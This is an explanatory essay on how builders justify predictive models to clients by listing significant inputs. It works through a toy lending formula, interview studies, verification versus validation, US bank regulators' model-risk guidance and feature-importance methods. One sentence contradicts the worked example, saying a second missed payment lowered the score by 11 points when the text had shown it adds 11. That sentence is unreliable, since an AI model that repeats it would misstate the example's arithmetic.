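# Explaining AI-driven decisions to clients through significant parameters, and what this can verify

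## How builders explain models to clients

A predictive model takes measured facts about a case and returns an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a customer will cancel a subscription. The organisation that acts on the estimate, the client, often commissions or buys the model from a builder, which may be an outside firm or a data science team elsewhere in the same company. The affected person, such as a loan applicant, usually has no contact with the builder or the model. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a third of the AI uses reported by 118 firms came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022.

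Builders often persuade clients that a model works by showing them the few inputs that most affect its output, often called significant parameters, and explaining why they make sense. In a lending model, for example, missed payments raise the predicted risk and a steady income lowers it, which matches what a client with twenty years in lending has seen. The explanation is short, requires no mathematics, and draws on the client's knowledge of the business. But the client then infers that the algorithm works because its inputs are sensible, and this inference is easy to miss.

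### A small lending model

Real credit models can have hundreds of inputs. Two are enough to follow the argument by hand, so take an invented lender that gives every applicant a risk score, in percentage points:

score = 10 + 5M + 0.4(D − 30), plus 6 if M is at least 2 and D is above 40

M is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, and D is the debt-to-income ratio as a percentage. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 25. None of these numbers comes from a real lender, and the formula is simplified enough that an applicant with no missed payments and almost no debt gets a score below zero.

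An applicant with two missed payments and a D of 50 starts with a score of 10. The missed payments add 10, the debt adds 8, and the combination of the two adds another 6, so the total is 34 and the lender refuses the loan. With only one missed payment, the same applicant would score 23 and get the loan. The second missed payment therefore adds 11 points to this applicant's score, although the number in front of M is 5.

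The builder would say roughly that missed payments and debt drive the score, and that more of either means more risk. This is true, and a loan officer would immediately agree. But the officer would also agree with the same explanation if the model had a 1 instead of the 5, or if the refusal line were 60.

### Four meanings of "parameter"

The word "parameter" does not help. People in these conversations use it for at least four things.

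| What someone may mean | In the lending model | Who normally fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| An input, or feature | M and D | The builder, from the data available |
| A weight | 10, 5, 0.4 and 6 | The training procedure, from past loans |
| A setting chosen before training | Whether to allow an extra rule that combines M and D | The builder |
| A decision threshold | The refusal line at 25 | The client, or the builder on the client's behalf |

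To a machine-learning engineer, only the weight is strictly a parameter, meaning a number inside the model that the training procedure learns from data. The 2 and the 40 in the extra rule also count if the procedure found them. Clients mostly use the word to mean inputs, so they understand a "significant parameter" as an input that the builder presents as driving the output. The builder may base this on statistical significance, the size of an effect or some importance score, which are different things.

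Suppose the client sees the refused applicant and asks the builder to "adjust the parameters". That could mean dropping debt from the model, retraining it on newer loans, or forbidding the combined rule. It could also mean moving the refusal line from 25 to 35, which would get this applicant the loan without changing the model.

Statisticians had less trouble explaining their models. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* that a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, said people in statistics traditionally used simple linear models and assigned meaning to the parameters, while machine-learning developers often think only about the predictions. In a linear model, the weight on missed payments is the effect of each missed payment on the score. The lending model is almost linear, but that reading already fails for the applicant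 whose second missed payment lowered the score by 11 points. In a model with millions of weights, no single weight has a meaning that a client could use. Builders therefore explain the model in terms of its inputs, and run separate software to work out how much each one matters.

### What persuades a client

The most detailed account of such a conversation dates from 2017 and appears in *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018). The paper draws on six months Passi worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, and on more than fifty interviews there.

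In one project, the builders tried to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel their paid services. They had two candidate models. About 30% of the customers flagged by the better model did cancel, compared with about 20% for the other. One of the client's business analysts had expected 80% or 90%. Then the builders presented the results with a ranked list of the inputs, and within minutes both of the client's analysts described the results as useful. When the director of data science asked whether the results matched their gut feeling, one of them answered, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on." Performance figures came up once in an hour, and nobody looked through any customer accounts. Passi and Jackson conclude that the analysts judged the results only by the list of inputs.

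The other analyst then pointed out that an input the business thought important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be acting on that input, in which case its importance would have faded over time. This can happen. But a builder who has that answer ready can treat an expected input near the top as evidence for the model without treating a missing one as evidence against it, so it is hard to see what list would count against the model.

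The analysts went beyond the list and agreed to pilot tests to see whether acting on the predictions lowered the cancellation rate. Clients are not always pleased when a model agrees with their intuition. In another project at the same company, business staff considered a model a failure because its results only confirmed what they already knew.

A project on car loans for people with poor credit went differently. The data scientist had to predict whether an applicant's credit score was above 500, a threshold that mattered a great deal to dealers. He reported that 76% of the applicants the model placed above 500 did score above it, but he had reached this figure by deleting the hard cases, every applicant with a recorded score from 476 to 525. He could not explain how the model, a neural network, reached its decisions, and he thought that understanding them was "not that important". The client's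 team disagreed. Its project manager felt that the builders were only asking whether the team liked the numbers. The team did not like them, and without an explanation it did not trust the model enough even for a pilot.

The 30% and 76% figures aren't comparable, since the tasks differ and the second figure leaves out the cases near the line. Still, the model with disappointing figures and a sensible list got its pilot, while the model with no list did not. Passi and Jackson report that when the builders could not explain how or why a model worked, they moved the discussion to whether it worked, and how well. The director of data science wanted "implicit trust" in the outputs followed by "explicit verification" in a real-world trial, and said he was willing to call the project a failure if the trial went badly. The car-loan client turned down this offer, although a trial is a better way to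 find out whether a model works than a gut feeling about inputs.

Two projects in one company are weak evidence alone, but the Australian interviews point in a similar direction. Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO between February and April 2021. One recalled a first meeting where stakeholders wanted to see the risk profiles behind the risk score and nobody asked about the algorithm's predictive performance. The same participant's team had sometimes picked a model that performed slightly worse because it was easier to explain, so clients' desire for explanations can affect which model is chosen as well as how it is presented.

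Another CSIRO participant disagreed, arguing that explainability is a temporary aid while you establish the risks, and that you no longer need it once you know a system works most of the time. The two views may be closer than they look, because this participant was imagining a later stage, when the model has a track record. A new model has no track record with the client. At a first meeting, the client can either inspect the list of significant parameters or trust the builder's test figures, and only the list draws on anything the client knows.

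### What each side does with the list

People who receive these explanations read them similarly. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners: 14 doctors who also do research, and 12 policy researchers who study models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 said they look at the top five to eight inputs behind a prediction. Twenty-one also check the sign (whether an input pushed the output up or down), and 19 compare inputs by sign, rank and size. A reader who checked the refused applicant's explanation this way would find missed payments and debt, both pushing the score upwards, and would be satisfied.

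Most of them were uneasy about it, though. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked having no idea how accurate the explanation was. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to cases close to it. None understood the inner workings of any other method they used. And these were researchers who worked with the tools regularly, with at least about six months of experience. A client who sees such a list twice a year is unlikely to be better placed. (Whether people who read these lists then judge models well is something only experiments can settle.)

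Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten named communication with non-technical people as a challenge, and seven named the lack of a standard approach. To explain models to technical colleagues, they had LIME and SHAP. SHAP computes Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. They had no standard method for end users, and several built something new for each project. One participant decided what to say by asking how much the listeners knew and how much they were "willing to take". Another thought that the inner workings would only overwhelm users, and preferred to give them a pilot test and measures of robustness and performance that they could understand.

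Builders may have reasons other than clarity for keeping an explanation short. One participant in the study by Habiba and colleagues described a system for detecting car insurance fraud, where fully explaining why the system flagged a claim would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. Nine of the 14 participants mentioned a conflict between explaining a system and protecting its security or people's privacy. A client who sees five inputs therefore cannot assume that the others were unimportant, because the builder may have left them out to protect security or privacy.

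By the end of 2024, listing a model's important inputs was routine, at least in British finance. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the firms that used AI applied some method of explanation, most often a general ranking of inputs by importance (72%) or SHAP (64%). Of the firms using AI, 88% also monitored accuracy and related measures. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they had, while 34% claimed complete understanding. The partial understanding was largely due to models bought from third parties, according to the survey, and the firms that buy these models depend most on what the builder chooses to show them.

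### What newer studies add

Research since 2025 suggests that clients are a little less gullible than they had seemed, and that the explanations they receive are a little more processed. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. They asked each to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to defend the order. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and considered a system without them a liability however well it could be explained. Once a system met those conditions, ease of understanding decided whether people would use it at all.

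This seems to conflict with the account of the Australian stakeholders, who never asked about performance, but both accounts are probably right. People who treat accuracy as a precondition may not bring it up, because they assume somebody has already checked it. If the client assumes the builder has checked, and the builder takes the client's approval of the list as a sign that all is well, the assumption can go untested for some time.

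One interviewee had built a credit-scoring model from unusual data, including how often people logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. Showing SHAP plots to the business team went badly because, in the builder's words, "They were so used to the regression coefficients." The team had learned to read parameters in the statistician's sense, as weights, while SHAP plots show shares assigned to inputs, which look similar but mean something else. The builder instead sorted the inputs by hand into three groups, according to whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex, and presented those. The builder said the bank's credit card base later grew by 40% while the bank stayed within the risk it was willing to take, which no ranking of inputs could have shown in advance.

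*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that practitioners no longer use SHAP and LIME unmodified, and increasingly customise the explanations to highlight the inputs and outputs most relevant to their stakeholders. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes how engineers went further after testing their explanations on experts. The experts skipped the detailed breakdown and looked straight for the recommendation, and one with no background in SHAP could not understand the section on what the values meant. So the engineers left out the raw values, rounded the numbers and put a one-sentence summary first. Some of the finance professionals Evite and colleagues interviewed now use language models to turn Shapley values into readable prose. One warned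 that the resulting explanation may bear little relation to the actual input, and that somebody has to keep checking it by hand.

Each of these changes is reasonable, but each adds someone's judgment to what the client is told about the model. In the lending model, a builder who tailors the explanation for a busy client will say "missed payments and debt" and skip the rule that adds 6 points when the two occur together. This makes no difference for the applicant who scored 34, because the score without the rule, 28, is also too high. But an applicant with two missed payments and a D of 42 scores 30.8 and is refused the loan only because of that rule, which the client would not know about from the builder's otherwise sensible explanation.

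The best recent figures on whether builders know their lists are right come from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which argues that explainability research should settle its foundations before adding more methods. *Position* surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, which assigns each input a share in the output. Respondents named 16 different techniques of this kind, and more of them had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research backed it (29.4%). Asked what had gone wrong, 44.1% ticked "I did not know how to check the explanation quality", and the same share found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. Just over a quarter did not know how to choose parameters in a fifth sense of the word, the settings of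 the explanation method itself.

The sample is small and mostly academic, with 70.6% of respondents working in academia and 17.6% in industry, so the survey's percentages cannot be read as rates for commercial builders. However, people who study these methods professionally ought to find them easier to check than consultants working to a deadline do.

The most common way builders checked whether an explanation was correct, used by 44.1%, was to compare it with expert knowledge; 35.3% used a quantitative measure. Another 14.7%, five people, had not checked but expected the explanation to be correct because it agreed with their expectations. These habits are worrying when the explanation is meant for a client. If a builder keeps a list of significant parameters because it looks right to people who know the field, the client's experts, who know the same field, are likely to approve it too. Their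 agreement adds very little evidence that the list is correct, because a list that would have surprised them was unlikely to reach the meeting.

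## What "the algorithm works" can mean

A client who has approved a sensible list of parameters will usually tell colleagues that the algorithm works, or that the builder has verified it. It is hard to tell from either phrase what anyone checked.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification* from *validation*, two words that clients tend to use interchangeably. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, takes its definition of verification from the international quality standard ISO 9000, which defines it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". In the glossary's definition of validation, the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which appear in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for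 Software and Systems*. They are "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

To verify the small lending model, someone could take the applicant with two missed payments and a D of 50, work out the score of 34 by hand, and check that the software also returns 34. The model would pass this test even if its formula were unrelated to who defaults. Validating it means finding out whether about a third of the applicants who score 34 default, and whether the model is accurate enough for the lender's purpose.

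A learned model leaves less to verify than an ordinary program. Tax law specifies what a payroll program should return for each employee, but nobody specified the 5 or the 0.4 in the lending model. The builder can verify that the software applies the trained formula and that the data arrive in the right units, but checking whether 5 is a good number is part of validation.

Even official definitions of verification and validation overlap. One definition of validation that NIST lists, from a systems-engineering body, is checking whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is what verification means elsewhere. The director of data science who wanted "explicit verification" of his models in a real-world trial also meant validation. So a client who asks whether the builder has verified the algorithm may be asking about software testing, accuracy, sensible reasons or profit. The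 builder can truthfully say yes about one of these while the client thinks the answer is about another.

### Six claims

"The algorithm works" can stand for at least six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The code follows its specification | Scores worked out independently, and a check on what reaches each input |
| The model predicts well on new cases | Outcomes of loans that played no part in training |
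| Its design and reasons are defensible | A critical review of the data, the assumptions and the formula |
| It keeps working as conditions change | The same comparison with outcomes, repeated after launch |
| A particular decision was right | The facts of that case and the lender's policy |
| Using it improves the client's results | A comparison with what happens without the model |

Any of them can fail while the others hold or seem to hold. Suppose the lender's software calculates D from yearly debt payments and annual income, but one broker's website sends monthly income instead. An applicant who pays $9,000 a year on debts out of an income of $30,000 should have a D of 30 and, with no missed payments, a score of 10. The software receives an income of $2,500, computes a D of 360 and returns a score of 142, meaning a 142% chance of default. The error doesn't affect the formula, or the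 builder's test figures, because the test data held annual incomes. The stated reason for refusing this applicant would be high debt, which sounds sensible. Somebody would probably notice a risk of 142%, but a mistake that moved scores by ten points could go unnoticed for years.

The extra 6 points for applicants with both missed payments and heavy debt could fail differently. Suppose the past loans included only 20 such borrowers. Six percentage points of 20 people is 1.2 defaults, so one unlucky borrower could account for most of the rule. The software would apply the rule correctly and any loan officer would find it plausible, but it would overstate the risk of new borrowers. If the builder measured accuracy on the same 20 loans, the error wouldn't show. A scientist whom Sanderson and colleagues interviewed warned that with little training data, an unusual case can produce "some really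 weird results", but this rule would be harder to catch because its results wouldn't look unusual.

Good predictions don't make a design defensible, either. The builder might replace the applicant's debt with their postcode and find that the model predicts just as well, because debt varies between neighbourhoods. The lender would then refuse people with no debts because their neighbours have them. The postcode might also be a proxy for race, and a test of overall accuracy would not reveal the resulting discrimination. Better Markets (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that AI models discriminate largely through such apparently neutral data.

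Whether an algorithm works can also change over time. Suppose banks begin to let struggling borrowers skip payments without recording them as missed. The applicant who scored 34 still has the same debts and troubles, but M is now zero, so the score falls to 18 and the lender grants the loan. The code hasn't changed, and the builder's explanation that missed payments and debt drive the score is as true as it was when the algorithm was sold.

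It is harder to tell whether a particular decision was right. If the scores are accurate, 66 of every 100 applicants who score 34 would have repaid. The lender may be right under its policy to refuse all 100, but it will never learn which 66 would have repaid. A refusal is more clearly wrong if it was based on two missed payments that belonged to someone else with the same name. The model would have correctly processed the data it received, and one such mistake would hardly change its average accuracy. The mistake could be found only by checking the applicant's file.

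Clients usually care most about their own results. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies technology in finance, lists improved pricing and portfolio performance "through better prediction of default risk" among the benefits of machine learning in lending. Better prediction does not guarantee these benefits, though they are reasonable to expect. If the lender's staff already refused nearly everyone who would score above 25, an accurate, defensible and stable model would barely change losses, and the lender would also have to pay for it. Unlike the ranked list of inputs, the pilot tests in the cancellation project could detect this kind of failure.

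### How American bank regulators divide the question

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing models, with a shorter text known as SR 26-2. The three are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, as the new text is titled, they divide validation into three parts:

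- **Conceptual soundness** concerns how the builder designed and constructed the model, including the assumptions, the choice of data, the judgment calls and the testing during development.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change.

These correspond fairly closely to the claims that the design is defensible, that the model predicts well, and that it keeps working. The review of construction and testing covers coding errors. No part deals with whether a single decision was right. For the client's results, the agencies want performance measured against the business use, and they warn that even a sound and accurate model can be high risk if people misapply it.

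The agencies mention interpretability measures, which include lists of significant parameters, only once. They write that for some models, such measures or a comparison with other models may be a more practical way to assess conceptual soundness than evaluating the theory. A list of inputs is therefore a recognised but optional assessment within one of the three parts of validation. The agencies also write that business staff can help improve a model by questioning its methods and assumptions, particularly when its outcomes are unexpected. But where a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies use outcomes analysis to test that judgment, whereas the experts in the client meetings used their own judgment to test the model.

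The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who can find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get them fixed. A client's business team normally has the standing but rarely knows enough about models.

The agencies accept that a bank buying a model from a vendor may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. Analysing outcomes is often the easiest of these, because a lender can compare scores with repayments in its own records without seeing the vendor's code. However, it has no repayment data for the people it refused.

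The guidance may have little force. The agencies say that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, that it is not enforceable, and that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

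The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, as "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test these systems. Better Markets wants the exclusion reversed because it leaves banks to govern the systems they understand least.

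Simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them don't count as models either. The small lending model looks like simple arithmetic, but it would probably count because a statistical procedure estimated its weights from past loans. If the lender's staff had made up the same formula, it probably wouldn't count, even though there would be less reason to trust it.

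### The OCC's framework for AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for AI titled *Super Intelligence*, the current administration's name for the technology. It covers credit decisions among other uses, but the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April principles already apply to the rest. It is a resource for the OCC's examiners and sets no requirements for banks. Its main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

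According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is only one of several factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use by risk. Others include the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The OCC also notes that complex and opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain, but that the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

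Better Markets published its criticism of the OCC's AI guidance for banks on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's objections that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also says the OCC omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, gave the agency some credit for addressing AI at all.

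The charge of inconsistency has some merit. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk but, according to Morrison Foerster, also suggests that boards may establish one. The two statements are compatible, but a bank could reasonably wonder which approach the OCC prefers. The complaint about boards is weaker in one respect, because the framework does give them a role, though it describes only what they "may" do. On unexplained refusals, the gap is in supervision more than in the law. Better Markets itself pointed out in August that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons.

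LeFlore asked how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why a model denied someone credit. The challenge is fair, but an explanation would not be enough to make the processes credible, since the applicant with the monthly income also had a clear one. Better Markets seems to recognise this. In a report published the week before, it called for both independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse decision.

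### An older use of sensible parameters

Asking experts whether a model looks reasonable was an established way to check simulation models before modern machine learning. These models imitate a system such as a factory or a queue on a computer, so that people can try out changes before paying for them. Robert Sargent, an engineer at Syracuse University, described fifteen of the field's methods for deciding whether such a model is good enough in *A Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (1984). Two of them resemble what builders now do with significant parameters.

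The closer match is face validity, which means asking people who know the system whether the model or its behaviour is reasonable. Sargent recommended it mainly for checking the concept behind a model, usually by having experts examine the flowchart or equations. For the lending model, an expert would see the 5, the 0.4 and the extra rule, and could object that 6 points is too much. A client who hears only "missed payments and debt" couldn't make such a specific objection.

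Another difference is that people wrote simulation models largely by hand, so an expert reading the equations was reviewing choices that somebody had made and could defend. With a learned model, the client's expert reviews a description that separate software produced, and that description may be wrong even when it sounds right.

The other method is sensitivity analysis. The modeller changes the inputs and internal parameters, observes the effect on the output, and checks that the same relationships occur in the real system. Sargent added that the modeller should make sure any parameter with a large effect is accurate before anyone uses the model. For example, if a second missed payment can add 11 points to a score, the lender should be certain whose payments they were. Builders tend to present the same finding to clients as reassurance, though Sargent treated it as a reason for extra care.

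Most of the other thirteen methods need something besides an expert's opinion. One is to hold back part of the historical data and test the model on it, another is to forecast the system's behaviour and compare the forecast with what happens, and a third is to give the model extreme values and check whether the output is still plausible. The last would have revealed that the lending model gave some applicants a risk below zero. According to Sargent, most of the testing falls under operational validity, which is whether the model's output is accurate enough for its purpose. He thought high confidence in a model was usually impossible without data on how the real system behaves.

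Sargent also described three older schools of thought. Rationalists deduce a model from assumptions that everyone supposedly knows to be true. Empiricists want every assumption and outcome tested. Positive economists care only whether a model predicts, whatever its assumptions. The analysts who approved the cancellation model based on its inputs were reasoning like rationalists, and the data scientist who saw little need to understand his car-loan model was reasoning like a positive economist. In 1967 Naylor and Finger proposed using all three approaches in sequence. The modeller first bases the assumptions on theory, observation, general knowledge and intuition, then tests them against data where possible, and finally compares the model's behaviour with the real system's. A client who approves a list of sensible inputs has completed roughly the first stage.

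Clients still have a role in judging whether a model is valid. In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2012) prefers that users make this decision rather than the development team, provided that they are heavily involved while the team tests the model. For large or risky projects, he recommends an independent third party. He also distinguishes validity from credibility, the confidence users need before they will act on a model. An hour's presentation of significant parameters can give clients much of that confidence, whether or not the model is valid.

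He recommends setting the required accuracy before development starts or very early in it, which would have helped in that cancellation meeting. The analyst who welcomed a model far less accurate than expected apparently had no agreed figure to hold the builders to.

### The inference from sensible inputs

Builders and clients seldom spell out the reasoning that leads from the list to the conclusion. Written out, it has three premises:

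1. The listed inputs are the ones that drive the model.
2. A model driven by such inputs is sound.
3. The client can judge both.

Therefore the algorithm works.

If all three premises are true, they only partly support the claim that the model's design and reasons are defensible. A critical review would also cover the weights, the training data and the refusal line, which a list of inputs leaves out.

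The list of significant parameters can also give a fair reason to expect good results. A model that relies on missed payments seems likelier to predict well for new borrowers, and to keep doing so if the economy changes, than one that relies on the battery level of the applicant's phone. But its predictions still have to be compared with outcomes, and the comparison could show that it predicts poorly. The list doesn't support the remaining claims, because it contains no test of the software, no facts about whether an applicant's records are correct, and no information about what the lender would have earned without the model.

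A strange list of significant parameters is more informative than a sensible one. If the phone's battery turned out to be the strongest input in a lending model, the client would be right to stop the project until somebody could explain why. When the list looks sensible, the client still has to check that it describes the model correctly, because the experts may have approved a design that the model doesn't follow.

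## The parameters that drive a whole model

A builder who calls an input significant may mean that its effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, that its effect is large, or that the model predicts worse without it. An input can have one of these properties without the other two, but a client who reads the word will probably assume all three.

### Coefficients and their significance

In a regression model, an input's weight is its coefficient, the difference one more unit makes while the other inputs stay the same. In the small lending model, M's coefficient is 5, leaving aside the extra 6-point rule. Many credit models are logistic regressions, which work with the odds of default, the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Each extra unit of an input with coefficient b multiplies these odds by e^b.

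The training procedure estimates coefficients from a sample of past loans, and another sample would have given slightly different numbers. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between samples. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives z, and by convention the coefficient counts as significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2. The p-value is the probability of getting a z at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero and the model's other assumptions held.

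Suppose a logistic model has an input with a coefficient of 0.002 and a standard error of 0.0005. Then z is 4 and the p-value is about 6 in 100,000, which is highly significant. But e^0.002 is 1.002, so one more unit raises the odds of default by only 0.2%, and a borrower with a 10% risk goes to 10.02%. Whether that is negligible depends on the unit. If the input is the number of credit cards, going from one card to five raises the odds by 0.8%. If it is the number of days an account was overdrawn last year, going from none to 365 roughly doubles them. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) measures age in decades and smoking in packs a day because years and single cigarettes would make real differences look tiny.

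The standard error also shrinks as the dataset grows. With a hundredth of the loans, it would be 0.005, z would be 0.4, and the same coefficient would count as insignificant. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association states that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). Any effect, however small, can produce a low p-value if the sample is large enough, and a large effect can produce a high p-value if the sample is small.

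The extra rule in the lending model is an example of the second case if it rests on only 20 past borrowers. If about a third of them defaulted, the standard error of their default rate is around 10.6 percentage points, so an extra 6 points gives a z of about 0.6. The effect of a rule that decides whether some applicants get a loan may therefore be statistically indistinguishable from zero, while an input that barely changes anyone's odds easily passes the significance test.

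A list of significant parameters has a further problem if the builder chose them for their significance. A builder who tests 200 inputs unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% level should expect about ten to pass, and the client may see only those ten. According to the association's statement, readers cannot properly interpret results selected this way unless they know how many tests there were and how the analyst chose among them.

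A statistically significant variable may still be a poor predictor. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) takes its main example from genetics, where researchers had found many significant variants for complex diseases but still could not usefully predict who would get them. The paper argues that the problem is common in simple data too. Even a variable with a large effect may add little to prediction overall if it rarely applies. If a recent bankruptcy added 30 points to the lending score but only one applicant in 2,000 had one, leaving it out would not change the scores of the other 1,999.

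### Comparing inputs with different units

A weight's size depends on the unit of its input, so comparing weights doesn't show which input matters more. The lending model, again without the extra rule, adds 5 points for each missed payment and 0.4 for each percentage point of debt ratio. The first weight is over twelve times the second, but if the builder recorded the debt ratio as a fraction, 0.50 instead of 50, its weight would be 40 and the scores would stay the same.

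The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the input's standard deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ. With standard deviations of 0.8 missed payments and 15 points of debt ratio, a typical difference is worth 5 × 0.8 = 4 points for missed payments and 0.4 × 15 = 6 points for debt, so debt now ranks above missed payments. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, accept the squared coefficient as a measure of importance only if the builder has standardised the inputs like this.

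The new order depends on these applicants as much as on the model. At a branch where debt ratios average about 30, with a standard deviation of 5, a typical difference in debt changes the score by only 2 points, and missed payments rank first again.

### Permutation importance

For models without readable coefficients, such as those made of hundreds of decision trees, builders measure importance by changing the inputs and watching what happens. *xplainfi*, a 2026 paper on software for such measurements, traces the best-known method to Leo Breiman, who introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average many trees. The method works like this:

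1. Take loans that played no part in training and measure the model's average error on them.
2. Shuffle one input among the applicants, so that each gets somebody else's value, and leave the other inputs alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results.

As a formula, with L for the error on one loan, y for what happened and f for the model:

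importance of input j = average L(y, f(x with j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

For the lending model, we can record each past loan as 100 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and use squared error. Suppose that 15% of borrowers default, that missed payments and debt are unrelated, and that the scores without the extra rule match the true default rates. Giving everyone a score of 15 would then produce an average squared error of 1,275, compared with 1,223 for the model. Shuffling missed payments raises the model's error by 32, and shuffling debt raises it by 72. These increases are twice the squares of the figures above, 4 for missed payments and 6 for debt.

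Debt is therefore the more important input for this model. But the whole model reduced the error by only 4%, from 1,275 to 1,223. The model isn't necessarily bad, because nobody can tell from two facts which individuals will default. However, builders often draw these scores as bars scaled to the longest one, and the bars would look the same if the model had reduced the error by 40%.

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a trained model loses on test data with known outcomes when one input's values are shuffled among applicants. It assumes that the shuffled applicants are realistic enough for the model's output to be meaningful. However, shuffling can produce combinations that occur nowhere in the data, such as a huge mortgage and almost no income, so the model was never trained on them. Conditional permutation avoids this by drawing each replacement value from people who are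 similar in the other inputs, but this requires modeling how the inputs are related.

### Removing an input and retraining

The builder can also delete the input, train a new model on what is left, and compare the two models' errors on fresh data:

importance of input j = average L(y, new model without j) − average L(y, original model)

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) is statisticians' name for retraining a model without one input and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Assuming that training works about equally well both times, the result is the accuracy the builder would lose by never collecting that input. The method requires the training data and the training procedure as well as the model, and testing every input of a 300-input model means retraining it 300 times.

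In the lending example, removing missed payments raises the error by 16 and removing debt raises it by 36, each half the corresponding permutation score. When the builder shuffles debt, the old model still applies its weight of 0.4 to another person's debt ratio, and its error of 1,295 is worse than that of a constant guess. The retrained model avoids this extra error because it doesn't use the debt ratio. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for squared error and an ideal model, the removal score is always half the conditional permutation score. They use this to argue that the two methods measure the same thing, although textbooks put them in separate families.

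Ordinary permutation and removal scores can differ in more than scale. If missed payments and debt had a correlation of 0.6, each would carry some of the other's information, and the removal scores would fall to about 10 and 23. The permutation scores would stay at 32 and 72, since the original model uses both inputs as much as before. Neither set of scores is wrong, but they suit different purposes. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of a house's floor area and number of rooms, which carry overlapping information. A model builder who wants to know what each input adds should reduce its score to account for the overlap, while one who only wants useful predictors has no reason to.

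*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows the disagreement on real data covering 731 days of bicycle rentals, with 12 inputs such as temperature and season. A random forest explained 90% of the variation on test data, which is good by ordinary standards, but the two methods still ranked its inputs differently. A client would normally receive one of these rankings and never learn about the other.

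### Partial dependence curves

An importance score has no direction. It doesn't reveal whether more debt raises or lowers the risk, or whether the effect levels off. For that, builders draw a partial dependence curve. They set one input to the same value v for every applicant, keep everyone's other inputs as they are, and average the model's outputs. Then they repeat this for other values of v:

curve for input j at v = average over applicants of f(v, the applicant's other inputs)

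This requires a model and a set of applicants, but not their outcomes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the curve as the isolated, average effect of an input on the prediction.

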